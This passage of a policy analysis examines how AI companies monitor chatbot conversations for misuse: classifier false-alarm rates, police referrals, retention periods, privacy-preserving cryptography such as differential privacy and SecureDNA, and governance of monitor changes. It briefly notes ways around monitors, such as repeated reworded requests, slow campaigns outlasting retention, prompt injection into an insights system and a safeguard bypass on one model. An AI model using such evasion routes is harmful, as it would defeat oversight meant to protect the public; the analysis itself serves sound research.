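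Here b is one in a million and f is one in a thousand, so false flags far outnumber true ones. Raising d from 99% to 100% would add ten true flags and barely change the result. Cutting f to a hundredth of its value would help a great deal, but about ten flags in eleven would still be wrong.

A company could not send a million names to the police, so it needs a second check. Suppose that this check and a third one each keep 95% of the real threats and 1% of the harmless users that reach it.

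| Stage | Real threats still flagged | Harmless users still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier screens everyone | 990 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| After a second check | 941 | 10,000 | 9% |
| After a third check | 893 | 100 | 90% |

Both extra checks together would leave the company with a list that the police could reasonably investigate. They would also drop 97 of the real threats the classifier had caught, on top of the ten it had missed. Some of those 97 would be cases like Tumbler Ridge, in which a reviewer looks at a true flag and decides it isn't serious enough.

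How much privacy users lose depends on who does the second check. If people do it, they must read the conversations of about a million harmless users. At five minutes per user, this would take about 46 full-time reviewers a year. It may take longer, because OpenAI's reviewers also look at the surrounding conversation and at behaviour over time.

If software does the second check and people do only the third, reviewers read about 11,000 users' conversations instead. This large reduction is a good reason to put a slower, more capable model between the first classifier and the staff. But the table assumes that the checks make mistakes independently. Two language models might misread the same dark jokes or crime novel scenes, and then far more than 1% of the false flags would reach human reviewers.

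None of these rates comes from a real company. OpenAI's 200 referrals in a quarter show that few cases reach the end of the process, but reviewers could have read the conversations of 2,000 people or two million to produce them, and the referrals could be nearly all correct or mostly wrong. Knowing how many conversations reviewers read and how many referrals the police found to be baseless would narrow the possibilities considerably.

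### How stored chats reach courts and investigators

Police and lawyers can also obtain conversations that no monitor flagged. A Washington Post review, which TechSpot summarises, found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years. The true number is probably higher, because much evidence from investigations and lawsuits never becomes public. Chatbot conversations generally lack the legal protection that covers what people tell their lawyers or doctors.

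Chats often reach police or opposing lawyers without the AI company's involvement. Police searching a suspect's phone can open the app and read them. In civil cases, the other side can demand chats through discovery, the stage at which each party must hand over relevant evidence. When one teenager sued four social media companies over harm to his mental health, their lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, which included a question about something his father had said about a possible settlement. The teenager's lawyers later settled with three of the companies and dropped the case against the fourth. One of his lawyers said the chats hadn't affected the outcome.

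Governments can also demand records from the company. Their requests to OpenAI for the content of users' conversations rose from 75 in the second half of 2025 to 146 in the first half of 2026. In the earlier period, OpenAI disclosed data for 62 of the 75, but for only one of ten emergency requests. Anthropic received two requests for content in the second half of 2025, covering eight accounts, and seven requests to preserve data for 29 accounts while investigators sought a legal order to see it.

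These counts don't measure referrals. None of Anthropic's categories covers reports it makes unprompted, so the table for 2025 doesn't show whether it made any.

The broadest known order to keep chats came from a copyright lawsuit, not a case about misuse or crime. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including output from conversations that users had deleted. The New York Times and the other publishers suing OpenAI wanted evidence of how ChatGPT used their articles. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and its duty to keep new chats under the order ended that September.

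To separate the risks of monitoring from those of storing conversations, it helps to ask whether a record would exist if the company switched its monitor off. A saved chat history would, because users want to return to old conversations, so the risk from the teenager's chats and the logs in the copyright case comes from storage. A risk score, a reviewer's notes or a list of suspected users exists only because of monitoring. Some records fall in between. If a company keeps a flagged chat long after it would have erased an ordinary one, the user wrote the text, but a court can still obtain it because of the monitor.

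The difference affects the remedy. Storing the teenager's chats for less time might have kept them out of his lawsuit, but ending misuse monitoring wouldn't have. A company that deletes ordinary chats quickly could still hold a sensitive archive of everything its monitor flagged.

### Whether wider referral is function creep

Warning the police about planned violence was already one of the monitor's purposes, so OpenAI's wider referrals aren't function creep in Koops's sense. OpenAI's reviewers were considering whether to call the police in June 2025. Gizmodo reported that, before the Tumbler Ridge killings, the company had also said publicly that it might report users who posed an imminent threat to others.

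However, OpenAI has loosened the limit on that purpose. In June 2025 reviewers looked for "credible and imminent planning". By April 2026 OpenAI was willing to act on a "potential risk of imminent and credible violence", even if the user hadn't described a plan. This change fits Naarttijärvi's description of a safeguard rollback.

A weaker safeguard can still be the right choice. The old test failed in a case where eight people died, and OpenAI is clearly not reporting everyone who writes something violent, since it makes only 200 referrals a quarter and has hundreds of millions of users. The way it made the change is harder to defend, because it decided privately, justified the decision to ministers who were threatening regulation, and still hasn't published the detailed criteria its reviewers apply.

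The evidence so far suggests that this is the intended purpose pursued more aggressively, but judging whether it is also done better would require knowing what happened to those 200 people. Palm Beach County looks like a success, and the Brazilian case remains in dispute. The wider test would become function creep if OpenAI began reporting users for something other than danger to life, such as taking drugs or planning an unlawful protest. The same classifiers and reviewers could do that after a policy change, and readers couldn't detect it from a published total of referrals that wasn't broken down by reason.

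## What cryptography and privacy proofs can guarantee

Anyone who reads a company's total of police referrals has to trust the company's count. Cryptographers try to reduce the need for trust by designing monitors with mathematical limits. Each design comes with a proof of some property, for example that a company can't read pictures that aren't on its list. The proof depends on stated assumptions, such as that certain organisations won't secretly cooperate. A proof is stronger evidence than an experiment if its assumptions are true, because it also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but it may be worthless if the assumptions are false.

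### Finding only what two lists share

Private set intersection is a method for finding the entries two lists share without revealing the rest. Suppose one charity helps the Adams, Baker and Cohen families, and another helps the Baker, Diaz and Evans families. The charities would learn that they both help the Bakers, but neither would see the other names on the other's list.

Exchanging scrambled codes instead of names wouldn't be enough, because either charity could compute the code for every surname in the phone book and look up the ones it received. The code has to depend on a secret key. Google (2021) describes oblivious hashing, in which one side holds the key and the other holds the names. The second charity disguises each name with a random number and sends it to the first, which applies its key and sends the result back. The second charity then removes the disguise and gets a keyed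 code for each name, without seeing the key or revealing the names. The first charity sends the keyed codes of its own families, and the second looks for matches.

The exchange requires extra computing and communication, but the charities get a proof that it reveals only the overlap between their lists (and usually the length of each list). The proof does not ensure that the lists are honest. If the second charity entered every surname in the phone book, it would learn the first charity's whole client list without invalidating the proof.

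Proofs also differ in how much bad behaviour they cover. Some hold only if participants are "semi-honest", meaning they follow the procedure but learn whatever they can from it. Stronger proofs also cover "malicious" participants, who break the rules.

### Matching pictures that the company can't read

*Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication* (Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2021) applied this kind of matching to encrypted messaging. Some of its designs put the list of fingerprints on the user's phone, which is acceptable only if the list can be public. In others, the phone and the company's server compute the answer together, and the user learns neither the list nor whether a picture matched. The company learns only whether the picture's fingerprint is on the list or, in another version, close to an entry, according to *Techniques for detecting known illegal material in end-to-end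 encrypted communications*, a set of slides from the IETF, the internet standards body. Apple's design went further by hiding the matches until an account had enough of them.

*SoK* (Scheffler and Mayer, 2023), a survey of 119 papers on moderating encrypted content, reports that Kulshrestha and Mayer's method took 10.5 seconds and 395 kilobytes of communication to check a picture against a list of 16.7 million entries. That is tolerable for an occasional picture, but a phone checking 100 holiday photos one at a time would need more than 17 minutes of computing. The survey classes the method as secure against malicious users and companies. However, no such method can stop two offenders from encrypting a picture themselves before they send it.

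Scheffler and Mayer call this kind of protection "partial client privacy". Only messages that the software flags lose their secrecy, so the guarantee doesn't protect harmless messages flagged by mistake. The survey applies Apple's measured rate of 3 false matches in 100 million to 4.5 billion harmless pictures a day, a 2017 estimate for WhatsApp. About 135 innocent pictures would lose their secrecy every day without any breach of the guarantee.

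Scheffler and Mayer warn that a corrupted list of material to detect could make the whole service as readable as an unencrypted one. Some researchers refuse to call such a service end-to-end encrypted. *Outside Looking In* concludes that user reports and metadata analysis are the methods most likely to preserve encryption's guarantees, and that the other detection methods it reviewed undermine them.

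### Checking a list without seeing it

If everything depends on the list, users need a way to check it. In the survey, 82 designs required users to trust something the company held, such as a secret list. About half of those papers mentioned the need for transparency, but only four offered a concrete way to provide it.

Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) designed three checks in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*. One lets users confirm that outside groups approved the list of fingerprints, using a threshold signature, a digital signature that is valid only if enough of the groups take part. If the rule required three of five child-safety organisations to sign, a company that added a fingerprint on its own couldn't produce a valid signature for the new list.

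Another check lets the company prove that a particular lawful picture isn't on the list, without revealing the list's contents. A newspaper could ask for this proof about a famous protest photograph. The last check ensures that users eventually learn about false matches that exposed their pictures. The notice is delayed to give investigators time to act when a match is real.

The researchers describe the protocols as practical, efficient and compatible with existing private matching systems. Together, the protocols would have blocked some of the tampering that critics of Apple's plan feared, such as changes made under a secret order to the company alone. The signature check relies on the approving groups being independent. If one government controlled enough of them, its additions would carry a valid signature.

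Even honest groups can't use these methods to prove that every entry belongs on the list. A signature shows that a group approved a fingerprint, but only someone who looks at the picture can judge whether the group was right. The law stops the public from looking, and a disguised entry like the one Jain and colleagues made can fool the people who do. Proofs of exclusion cover only the pictures somebody thinks to ask about. That would include the famous photograph, which the newspaper would ask about, but not 1,000 views of a hotel room.

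A limit on the list's length might help there. The survey mentions a design by James Bartusek and colleagues that lets everyone verify that a list has no more than an agreed number of entries. A government that needed about 1,000 entries for each room would then have to displace real entries. Scheffler and colleagues say that technology alone can't fully resolve the problem of trusting the list or the software that uses it.

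### SecureDNA and a list that is itself dangerous

Some screening lists could themselves help someone cause harm. Companies that make DNA to order need to refuse orders for sequences from dangerous viruses, but a complete list of those sequences would tell an attacker what to order and how to avoid detection. The orders are sensitive too, because they may contain trade secrets. SecureDNA, a free screening system launched in late 2022, hides both the list and the orders. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works.

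Software at the DNA company cuts each order into short pieces and disguises them. Separate key servers turn the disguised pieces into keyed codes without seeing the DNA. The company sends those codes to a database that holds only the codes of hazardous pieces. The database returns any matches, along with a signed, dated record of which version of its hazard list it used, so the company can later prove it screened the order.

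Anyone with the whole key could reconstruct the list and the orders by guessing sequences. SecureDNA therefore splits the key by secret sharing, as Apple's design did. In the paper's example, any three of five servers can apply the key together. The system regularly replaces the shares, so a thief would have to break into three servers between replacements. The servers also limit how many sequences anyone can check, because someone with unlimited checks could also guess the list.

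Screening DNA with this kind of privacy is cheap. Baum and colleagues ran their prototype for about $8,000 a year and estimated that $50,000 of hardware could screen all the DNA made worldwide for the next five years. They tested it on more than 150,000 genes and shorter fragments that companies in the United States, Europe and China had already made. It would have refused 0.41% of the genes. The researchers found that every refused gene came from something closely related to the hazard it matched, so they counted no false alarms. That definition is generous, because refusing a laboratory with good reason to study a related virus wouldn't count as a false alarm. SecureDNA lets authorised laboratories present a certificate for such orders. The test used ordinary orders, so it didn't measure how many dangerous ones would get through.

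Cryptographers had proved the security of SecureDNA's underlying mathematics, but the proof did not cover the rest of the system. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2026) describes a serious weakness in those other parts. The key servers and the database did not reliably verify who was contacting them. If an honest DNA company connected to a corrupted server, an attacker could pose as that company and get around the limits that protect the list. The researchers built a working demonstration, and SecureDNA fixed the flaw in version 1.1.0.

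The earlier proof wasn't wrong, because it didn't cover those limits. SecureDNA's team told the auditors that it also watches for suspicious behaviour, using code the auditors hadn't seen. It added that the list's secrecy matters mainly for a few newly discovered hazards, because most of the others are already public. Sherman and colleagues still consider secrecy important, and point out that a much simpler system would be enough if it weren't.

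Two limits remain that no proof could remove. First, Sherman and colleagues note that a malicious buyer can use a company that doesn't screen, or buy a DNA synthesis machine for less than $50,000. Second, secrecy makes the list harder to audit. Baum and colleagues wanted nobody to know the complete readable list, which would protect well against leaks but leave nobody able to check all of it. However, the auditors describe the working system as having a curator who can read it.

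AI companies could borrow this approach for material that comes in a fixed form, such as a DNA sequence pasted into a prompt. It wouldn't work for most questions about weapons, because people can word the same question in many ways.

### What differential privacy promises

Insights systems also leak information through what they publish. Suppose a company reports that 151 chats mentioned a rare disease. Someone who already knows about 150 of them can work out that the remaining chat, Maria's, mentioned it too. If the company adds a small random number and reports 149 or 154 instead, that person can't be sure.

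Differential privacy turns this idea into a guarantee. Let M be the process that produces the published result, x and x′ two sets of data that differ by one record, and E any group of possible results. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceptions. If both are zero, the published result is equally likely with or without Maria's chat, so it reveals nothing about her or anyone else. If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, her chat can make a result at most 11% more likely. At ε = 1, it can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely, and at ε = 5, at most 148 times as likely.

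The guarantee holds no matter how much an attacker already knows or how much computing power they have. But it assumes that the company adds the noise correctly and counts every release, because the epsilons of separate releases from the same data add up.

### What URANIA keeps and loses

Anthropic wrote that Clio's rich descriptions made formal guarantees such as differential privacy difficult to apply. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (*Urania*, 2025) nevertheless built such a guarantee into URANIA, the Google system that Annamalai and colleagues also attacked.

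URANIA adds noise when it groups similar conversations, then adds noise to each group's size and drops groups whose noisy size is too small. A language model reads a sample of conversations from each remaining group and picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. URANIA adds noise to the count for each keyword and keeps the keywords that score highest. Another language model writes the group's description from those keywords alone. Because it never sees the conversations, users can't use them to give it instructions, as they can with Clio.

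Liu and colleagues prove that the epsilons of the separate steps add up to a limit for the whole system. They also measure how many topics are lost to the privacy protection, by checking how many of those that a simplified copy of Clio found in a public collection of chatbot conversations also appeared in URANIA's output. The total epsilon in the table includes the one for choosing the keywords. The table also shows the most that this total could raise an attacker's confidence that a particular conversation is in the data, starting from 1% and ignoring δ.

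| Privacy setting | Total ε | Most that a 1% suspicion could become | Topics kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | Certainty | 91% |
| Very low | 17 | More than 99.99% | 72% |
| Low | 14 | More than 99.9% | 46% |
| Medium | 8 | 97% | 27% |
| High | 5 | 60% | 8% |

At the settings that keep most of the detail, URANIA's mathematical privacy guarantee is almost meaningless. At the setting where the guarantee starts to become meaningful, URANIA loses more than 90% of topics, and the number of groups falls from about 3,700 to 300. The guarantee limits what an attacker could learn in the worst case, and real attackers would probably learn much less. But at the looser settings, the short list of keywords may protect users more than the guarantee does.

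The descriptions themselves were less affected. A language model preferred URANIA's descriptions to the simplified Clio's 62% to 70% of the time, but both sets scored poorly when a model graded them separately, averaging below 1.4 out of 5. Liu and colleagues also warn that the noise may remove some kinds of conversation entirely, and they couldn't tell which.

The proof protects each conversation separately, so someone who discusses an illness with a chatbot every day has much weaker protection. The researchers leave that problem to future work. The proof also covers only the published descriptions. The company still holds the original conversations, which a thief could steal or a court could demand.

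Google has since used URANIA on real prompts. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), a study of how people use Google's image tools, stresses that URANIA's privacy doesn't depend on a language model removing personal details correctly, which is an advantage over Clio. The study also claims that the summaries won't contain sensitive data even if the keywords do. That claim is too strong, because differential privacy limits probabilities and doesn't rule anything out. *SHIP* (2026) compares five methods with this kind of guarantee, including URANIA.

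### Why the guarantee can't identify an offender

A company can use differential privacy to spot a new scam. If 5,000 conversations involve the same fake-lawyer script, adding a little noise to the count won't hide the pattern, and the company can write a rule or train a classifier to catch the scam.

Finding one dangerous person is the opposite task. Suppose an alarm should go off 99% of the time when a certain user's only conversation describes a planned attack. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, the inequality requires the same alarm to go off at least 36% of the time when that conversation isn't there, which makes it useless. At ε = 5 the minimum falls to about one time in 150, which is still too high. In the earlier example of a billion users, even a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 flagged a million harmless people, who far outnumbered the real threats.

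The guarantee makes one person's data nearly irrelevant to the result, but an alarm about one person has to depend on that data, so better engineering can't remove the conflict. Rare dangers are hidden for a similar reason. If a dozen people were working on a weapon, URANIA would probably drop their conversations because the group is too small. A company that wants to both track trends and identify offenders therefore needs two systems, and a privacy proof for the first doesn't cover the second. Anthropic's version of Clio for finding misuse could not have this guarantee, because it links results to accounts.

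### Sealed processors and encrypted classifiers

A company could let a classifier read everything while preventing its own staff from looking. One way is to run the classifier in secure hardware, a sealed part of a processor that the machine's owner can't normally inspect. The hardware can also issue a signed statement identifying the program it is running.

Secure hardware is by far the faster option. The survey lists a malware checker that used it to search 67 million entries in a quarter of a millisecond, about 42,000 times faster than Kulshrestha and Mayer's search of a shorter list. The comparison is rough because the two systems did different jobs. The protection depends on the manufacturer being honest and the hardware resisting intrusion, and researchers have repeatedly extracted encryption keys from such hardware by measuring side effects of its operation. In all but one of the surveyed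 designs that used signed statements, only the company could check them, which gives users little reassurance.

The other way is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data. For example, it can add two encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted sum without decrypting either one. A classifier is a long series of such calculations, so in principle it can score a message without decrypting it. Privacy then relies on mathematics instead of a manufacturer, but the method is slow. The middle half of the machine-learning systems in the survey, most of which used some form of cryptography, took between half a second and 10 seconds, and wrongly flagged roughly 1% to 10% of harmless items. Those figures are from 2022 and predate guard models with billions of parameters, which need far more computation than the spam filters that dominated the early work.

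For a chatbot, neither method achieves much if it protects only the monitor. The company's server has to read the prompt to answer it, so the chatbot would have to run under the same protection.

### Legitimate categories and accurate classifiers

The proofs of private matching would still hold if someone replaced a list of abuse images with a list of protest posters. The company would still learn only about the matches. If the groups that approve the list agreed to the posters, their signatures would be valid too. Cryptography can show who approved a category and limit what else the search reveals, but whether a government should search for posters is a political and legal question.

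These guarantees also don't cover accuracy. Secure hardware can show that a company ran the classifier it said it would run, but the classifier will still make the same mistakes. In Lek and colleagues' test, Granite Guardian 2B flagged most of the harmless but alarming-sounding questions. It would flag just as many if a company could prove that it had run the model unaltered and in complete privacy.

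## Rules on where monitors run, what they keep and who can change them

Company policies, contracts and laws set limits on how long a company may keep a flagged chat and which employees may read it, since those limits can't be derived from a proof. Such rules are easier both to introduce and to abandon than new cryptography, so their value depends on who can undo them and whether anyone outside the company would notice.

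### Where the check happens

Suppose a stranger persuades a 14-year-old girl to send him a nude photo through a messaging app. The app could refuse to send the photo and store nothing. Her phone could warn her and let her decide. Or the company could record the attempt on its server, find that the same man has approached thirty other children, and report him to the police.

Only the server can connect the thirty cases, because it keeps records about the man. A thief could steal those records, and a court could demand them. A refusal or a warning needn't leave any record, but it doesn't stop the man from moving on to the next child.

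AI companies already block some requests immediately. Some of OpenAI's business customers have zero data retention, which means the company discards their prompts and answers after processing them. For these customers, OpenAI's existing safety systems judge each request separately. That can miss an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a refused request in the hope that one will work. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this tactic as a reason for keeping conversations.

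When a company blocks a request and stores nothing, the user only has one request refused if the alarm was false. This approach does little to prevent function creep, although users would notice if the chatbot began refusing political questions. They can't check whether the company stored anything.

Apple's Communication Safety feature, which is on by default for users under 18, runs on the child's own device. It checks photos and videos that the child receives or tries to send in Messages, AirDrop and some other apps. If it detects nudity, it blurs the picture, shows a warning and offers ways to get help, such as messaging a trusted adult or blocking the sender. Teenagers can still choose to continue, but children under 13 need a parent to enter a passcode if the family has set one. Apple doesn't receive the picture or learn that the feature detected nudity.

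This is close to what Levy and Robinson proposed for children's phones, and it avoids most of the risks of Apple's abandoned scanning plan. If the software mistakes a beach photo for a nude, the child sees an unnecessary warning, but no stranger sees the photo. But the feature can't stop two offenders from exchanging pictures on their own phones, and a frightened teenager may tap through the warnings.

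In iOS 27, Apple added a way for a child to report the sender when the phone detects nudity in an iMessage or a FaceTime video call. If the child does so, the picture goes to Apple for review, and the company may pass the report to the police. Apple can then learn of some cases it would miss if the phone just warned the child privately, but only those the child reports.

The same update added gore and violence to the categories the phone detects. That is a reasonable addition, but it shows that Apple can expand what a monitor looks for with a software update, even when the monitor runs on the phone. As with Apple's scanning plan, outsiders could at least examine the update.

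Governments can change the feature too. In June 2026 The Record reported that Britain's home secretary wanted technology companies to block nudity across the whole device by default and let users turn the block off only by passing an age check. According to The Next Web's *UK will legislate to make Apple and Google block nude images*, the minister Nandy later told MPs that the companies' proposals didn't go far enough. The government now plans a law, though it will reconsider if the companies introduce the protections first.

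A warning that families can switch off would then become a compulsory block. The pictures could stay on the phone, so the block itself would add little risk of a leak. But adults would have to prove their age to remove it, and some age checks create identity records like those Discord's supplier exposed.

### What companies keep and for how long

When a monitor runs on a company's server, the amount that can leak depends largely on how soon the company deletes conversations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published their retention periods.

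| Service | Ordinary conversations | Flagged or reviewed conversations |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | No stated limit after a ban (European policy) |
| Claude app | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 |
| Gemini app | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting | Up to 3 years if a person has reviewed them |
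| OpenAI's models, for developers | Up to 30 days | Longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm |
| Claude, for developers | Up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 |
| Gemini, for developers | 55 days | No separate period |
| Google's ordinary models on Google Cloud | Not logged for misuse monitoring | Up to 90 days |

An AI company can keep a chat that a user has deleted if the chat was flagged or the user was banned. Anthropic applies the same retention periods to businesses as to consumers in these cases, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?* OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lets the company keep banned content and accounts to protect its services, but gives no retention period.

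According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google keeps Gemini chats that human reviewers have read, even if the user later deletes them. These reviewers check the quality of answers as well as look for misuse, so Google may keep a chat without suspecting its author of misuse. Google disconnects chats from accounts before sending them to outside reviewers, which would make a leak less damaging unless the text itself revealed who wrote it.

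Similar services keep similar chats for very different periods. Gemini keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, while OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* allows the company to keep ChatGPT's for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Google also treats two groups of business users differently. When developers use Gemini directly, Google stores their prompts and answers for 55 days, according to its *Abuse monitoring*. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* shows that on Google Cloud, its service for larger systems, Google logs prompts to its ordinary models only after a classifier finds something suspicious. Neither company explains in these policies what misuse it would miss if it deleted the data sooner, so outsiders can't judge whether the longer periods are worth the risk.

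Deleting chats sooner reduces what a thief or a court can obtain. It also prevents anyone from searching old chats for a newly forbidden subject, which gives some protection against function creep. It doesn't reduce false alarms, and a patient attacker can spread a campaign over a longer period than the company keeps chats.

Deleting a flagged chat once a reviewer has cleared it would be an easy improvement, which Anthropic's published rule doesn't require. Early deletion would occasionally lose evidence, because a chat that looks harmless may matter if the same person later says something worse.

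A company can lengthen its retention period by editing its policy, and a court can override that policy. A court ordered OpenAI to preserve new chats for the New York Times lawsuit. A month after that duty ended, the company still held some users' data from April to September 2025 because the newspaper continued to demand it, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). Only a small legal and security team could access the data. The order did not affect customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had never stored their conversations.

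### Zero retention and its exceptions

Zero retention is therefore the strongest protection these companies offer against leaks, but OpenAI must approve each customer for it. Even then, OpenAI still runs its classifiers and keeps images that may show CSAM.

OpenAI can also withdraw the exemption for particular models and customers if it notifies the customers in writing beforehand. In one version of the withdrawal, it stores the customer's conversations in encrypted form and allows human review only if the law requires it. In another, called Safety Retention, its staff may read conversations that the classifiers flag. OpenAI can impose Safety Retention only if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", but OpenAI decides whether that condition is met.

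Anthropic doesn't normally offer zero retention for its most capable models. Its *Covered Models* lists six of these as of November 2026. Under a temporary arrangement, eligible businesses may use three of them without retention for their own internal work. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check these businesses' requests, and the company can withdraw the arrangement, for example in response to misuse.

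Google Cloud customers with a master agreement are exempt by default from misuse logging when they use Google's ordinary models. If they use Claude Fable or one of OpenAI's newer models there, Google Cloud logs every prompt and answer and keeps them for up to 30 days, unless the model's developer approves an exemption.

OpenAI's zero data retention has never applied to the consumer versions of ChatGPT (Free, Plus, Go and Pro), according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. The people whose chats are most personal therefore have weaker protection than a bank, which can negotiate its terms.

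Compulsory retention can also discourage outside scrutiny of AI models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests them, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*.

The systems OpenAI and Anthropic are developing to let customers hold the logs also change who reviews the alerts. In Anthropic's version, the company's software analyses a rolling window of activity and sends alerts to the customer, whose own staff decide what to do. One customer said, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

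Letting customers review their own alerts protects privacy, and customers may also have useful context. A hospital's compliance staff can read the whole conversation and may know that the employee behind an alert really does study toxins. But a company running a scam would also be reviewing its own alerts. OpenAI's version handles this better because OpenAI also receives a limited alert and can take action, and the customer can choose to share the conversation.

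In both versions, the developer's software has to read conversations to analyse them. When *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* appeared, neither company had published an independent audit of its design or explained whether someone suing the AI company could obtain logs from a customer's servers.

Technical safeguards could make it easier to check whether monitors follow these rules. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on this kind of infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and proof of which program a machine is running offer stronger guarantees than policy alone. Tetali also lists appeals and software updates among the remaining challenges.

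### Who reads, who decides and who reports

A manager at an AI company might want to know which users are helping to organise a strike. If the manager could add "strike" to the monitor's categories, run the search, read the flagged chats and send the names to someone outside, nobody else at the company would need to know. With each of those four powers held by a different team, the manager would need accomplices or a convincing lie for each team.

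The companies publish some rules on who can read what they keep. By default, Anthropic bars staff from reading the retained conversations of businesses that use its Covered Models. A small group of approved reviewers can open them for reasons such as an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Google allows only authorised employees to read flagged material from developers who use Gemini, and they do so through an internal review system.

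These rules reduce the risk that an employee leaks or browses conversations, and they barely weaken detection. But the company can change them, and a log helps only if someone other than the reviewers checks it. Anthropic offers some businesses audit logs of access to their data, but its consumer retention policy includes nothing similar for users.

The published rules contain much less about who may change the monitor's categories or approve a referral. OpenAI's European privacy policy allows it to share personal data with authorities, where the law permits, if it determines "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms, its policies or the law. OpenAI could start reporting people for much less than planned violence without changing that wording.

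A log of changes would make this easier to detect. For each change, it could record the old and new categories, who approved the change and why, and how many accounts the monitor flagged before and after. An outside auditor could read the full log, and the company could publish a shorter version later so that offenders wouldn't get an early warning. Anthropic already publishes something similar for retention. Its list of Covered Models gives the date each model became subject to the stricter rules. Anthropic also has some experience of giving outsiders access, since it let a university lab examine the published results of its insights system.

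The law offers some protection against new uses. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids companies from using personal data in ways incompatible with the purpose they collected it for. Regulators can investigate and impose fines. But the company is the first to judge what is compatible, and OpenAI's stated purposes already include preventing "illegal activity". A government that made a type of protest illegal could argue that searching for it served that purpose.

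Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 has a stricter procedure, although it applies to intelligence agencies, not AI companies. Agencies that intercept communications in bulk may examine them only for purposes on a list, and a minister must approve each purpose. A judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must approve the warrant and any purpose a minister later adds to it. Parliament's intelligence committee receives the list every three months.

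The public can't see that list, so people still have to trust the judges and the committee. Parliament can also change the law, but an agency can't add a purpose by itself, whereas an AI company can. The European Parliament wants a judge to make a similar outside decision before any compulsory scanning of messages.

Requiring approval for every change to an AI monitor would be too slow. When Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic needed to train a new classifier quickly. A sensible rule would let companies improve detection within an approved category, such as hacking, but require an outside decision before they add a new category. The British law also lets the minister add a purpose immediately in an emergency, after which a judicial commissioner has three working days to approve or reject it.

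### Making the model less dangerous

A company can also reduce the need for monitoring by limiting the model's dangerous knowledge. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Its failure rate doubled, but it still scored far above its predecessor's 33%.

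This approach doesn't require anyone to read users' conversations, and it works where a monitor can't. Moonshot made the model's weights public in November (Sebastian Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). Anyone can avoid Moonshot's monitors by running a copy on their own computer, but that copy still lacks the training that was removed.

The protection is only partial, because a model that scores 81% is still good at hacking. Users could also train their copies on the missing material, and Moonshot could put it back in a later version. Outsiders can test the public model's hacking ability, but without the original training data they can't confirm what Moonshot removed. Defenders of computer systems also lose some help, since finding a flaw to fix takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit.

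Removing such material is most useful against dangers that depend on rare technical knowledge, where it might let a company monitor fewer conversations or tolerate more missed alarms. It doesn't replace monitoring for most other misuse. A romance scammer needs fluent messages, not specialist knowledge, and someone who tells a chatbot about a planned shooting may not be asking for any help. Removal also doesn't stop users from uploading CSAM.

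### How the limits compare

The table rates how well each limit protects against the three hazards. "Attacks through the monitor" means outsiders deliberately triggering false alarms or extracting information.

| Limit | Leaks | Attacks through the monitor | Function creep | Detection given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block on the spot and store nothing | Strong | A false alarm costs one refusal | Weak, but users notice refusals | Misuse spread over many requests |
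| Warn on the user's device | Strong | False alarms stay private, but attackers can study the software | Weak, but outsiders can examine updates | Offenders who ignore the warning or turn it off |
| Delete conversations sooner | Moderate | Little | Prevents searches of old chats | Slow campaigns |
| Let the customer hold the logs | Moves the risk to the customer | The customer can clear false alarms | Moderate | Misuse by the customer itself |
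| Separate roles and log every change | Moderate, mainly against insiders | Little | Moderate | Little, though referrals may take longer |
| Require outside approval for new purposes | None | None | Strong if the approver is independent | New kinds of misuse during the wait |
| Remove dangerous training material | Only if it leads to less monitoring | Only if it leads to less monitoring | Only if it leads to less monitoring | None, but legitimate users lose some help |
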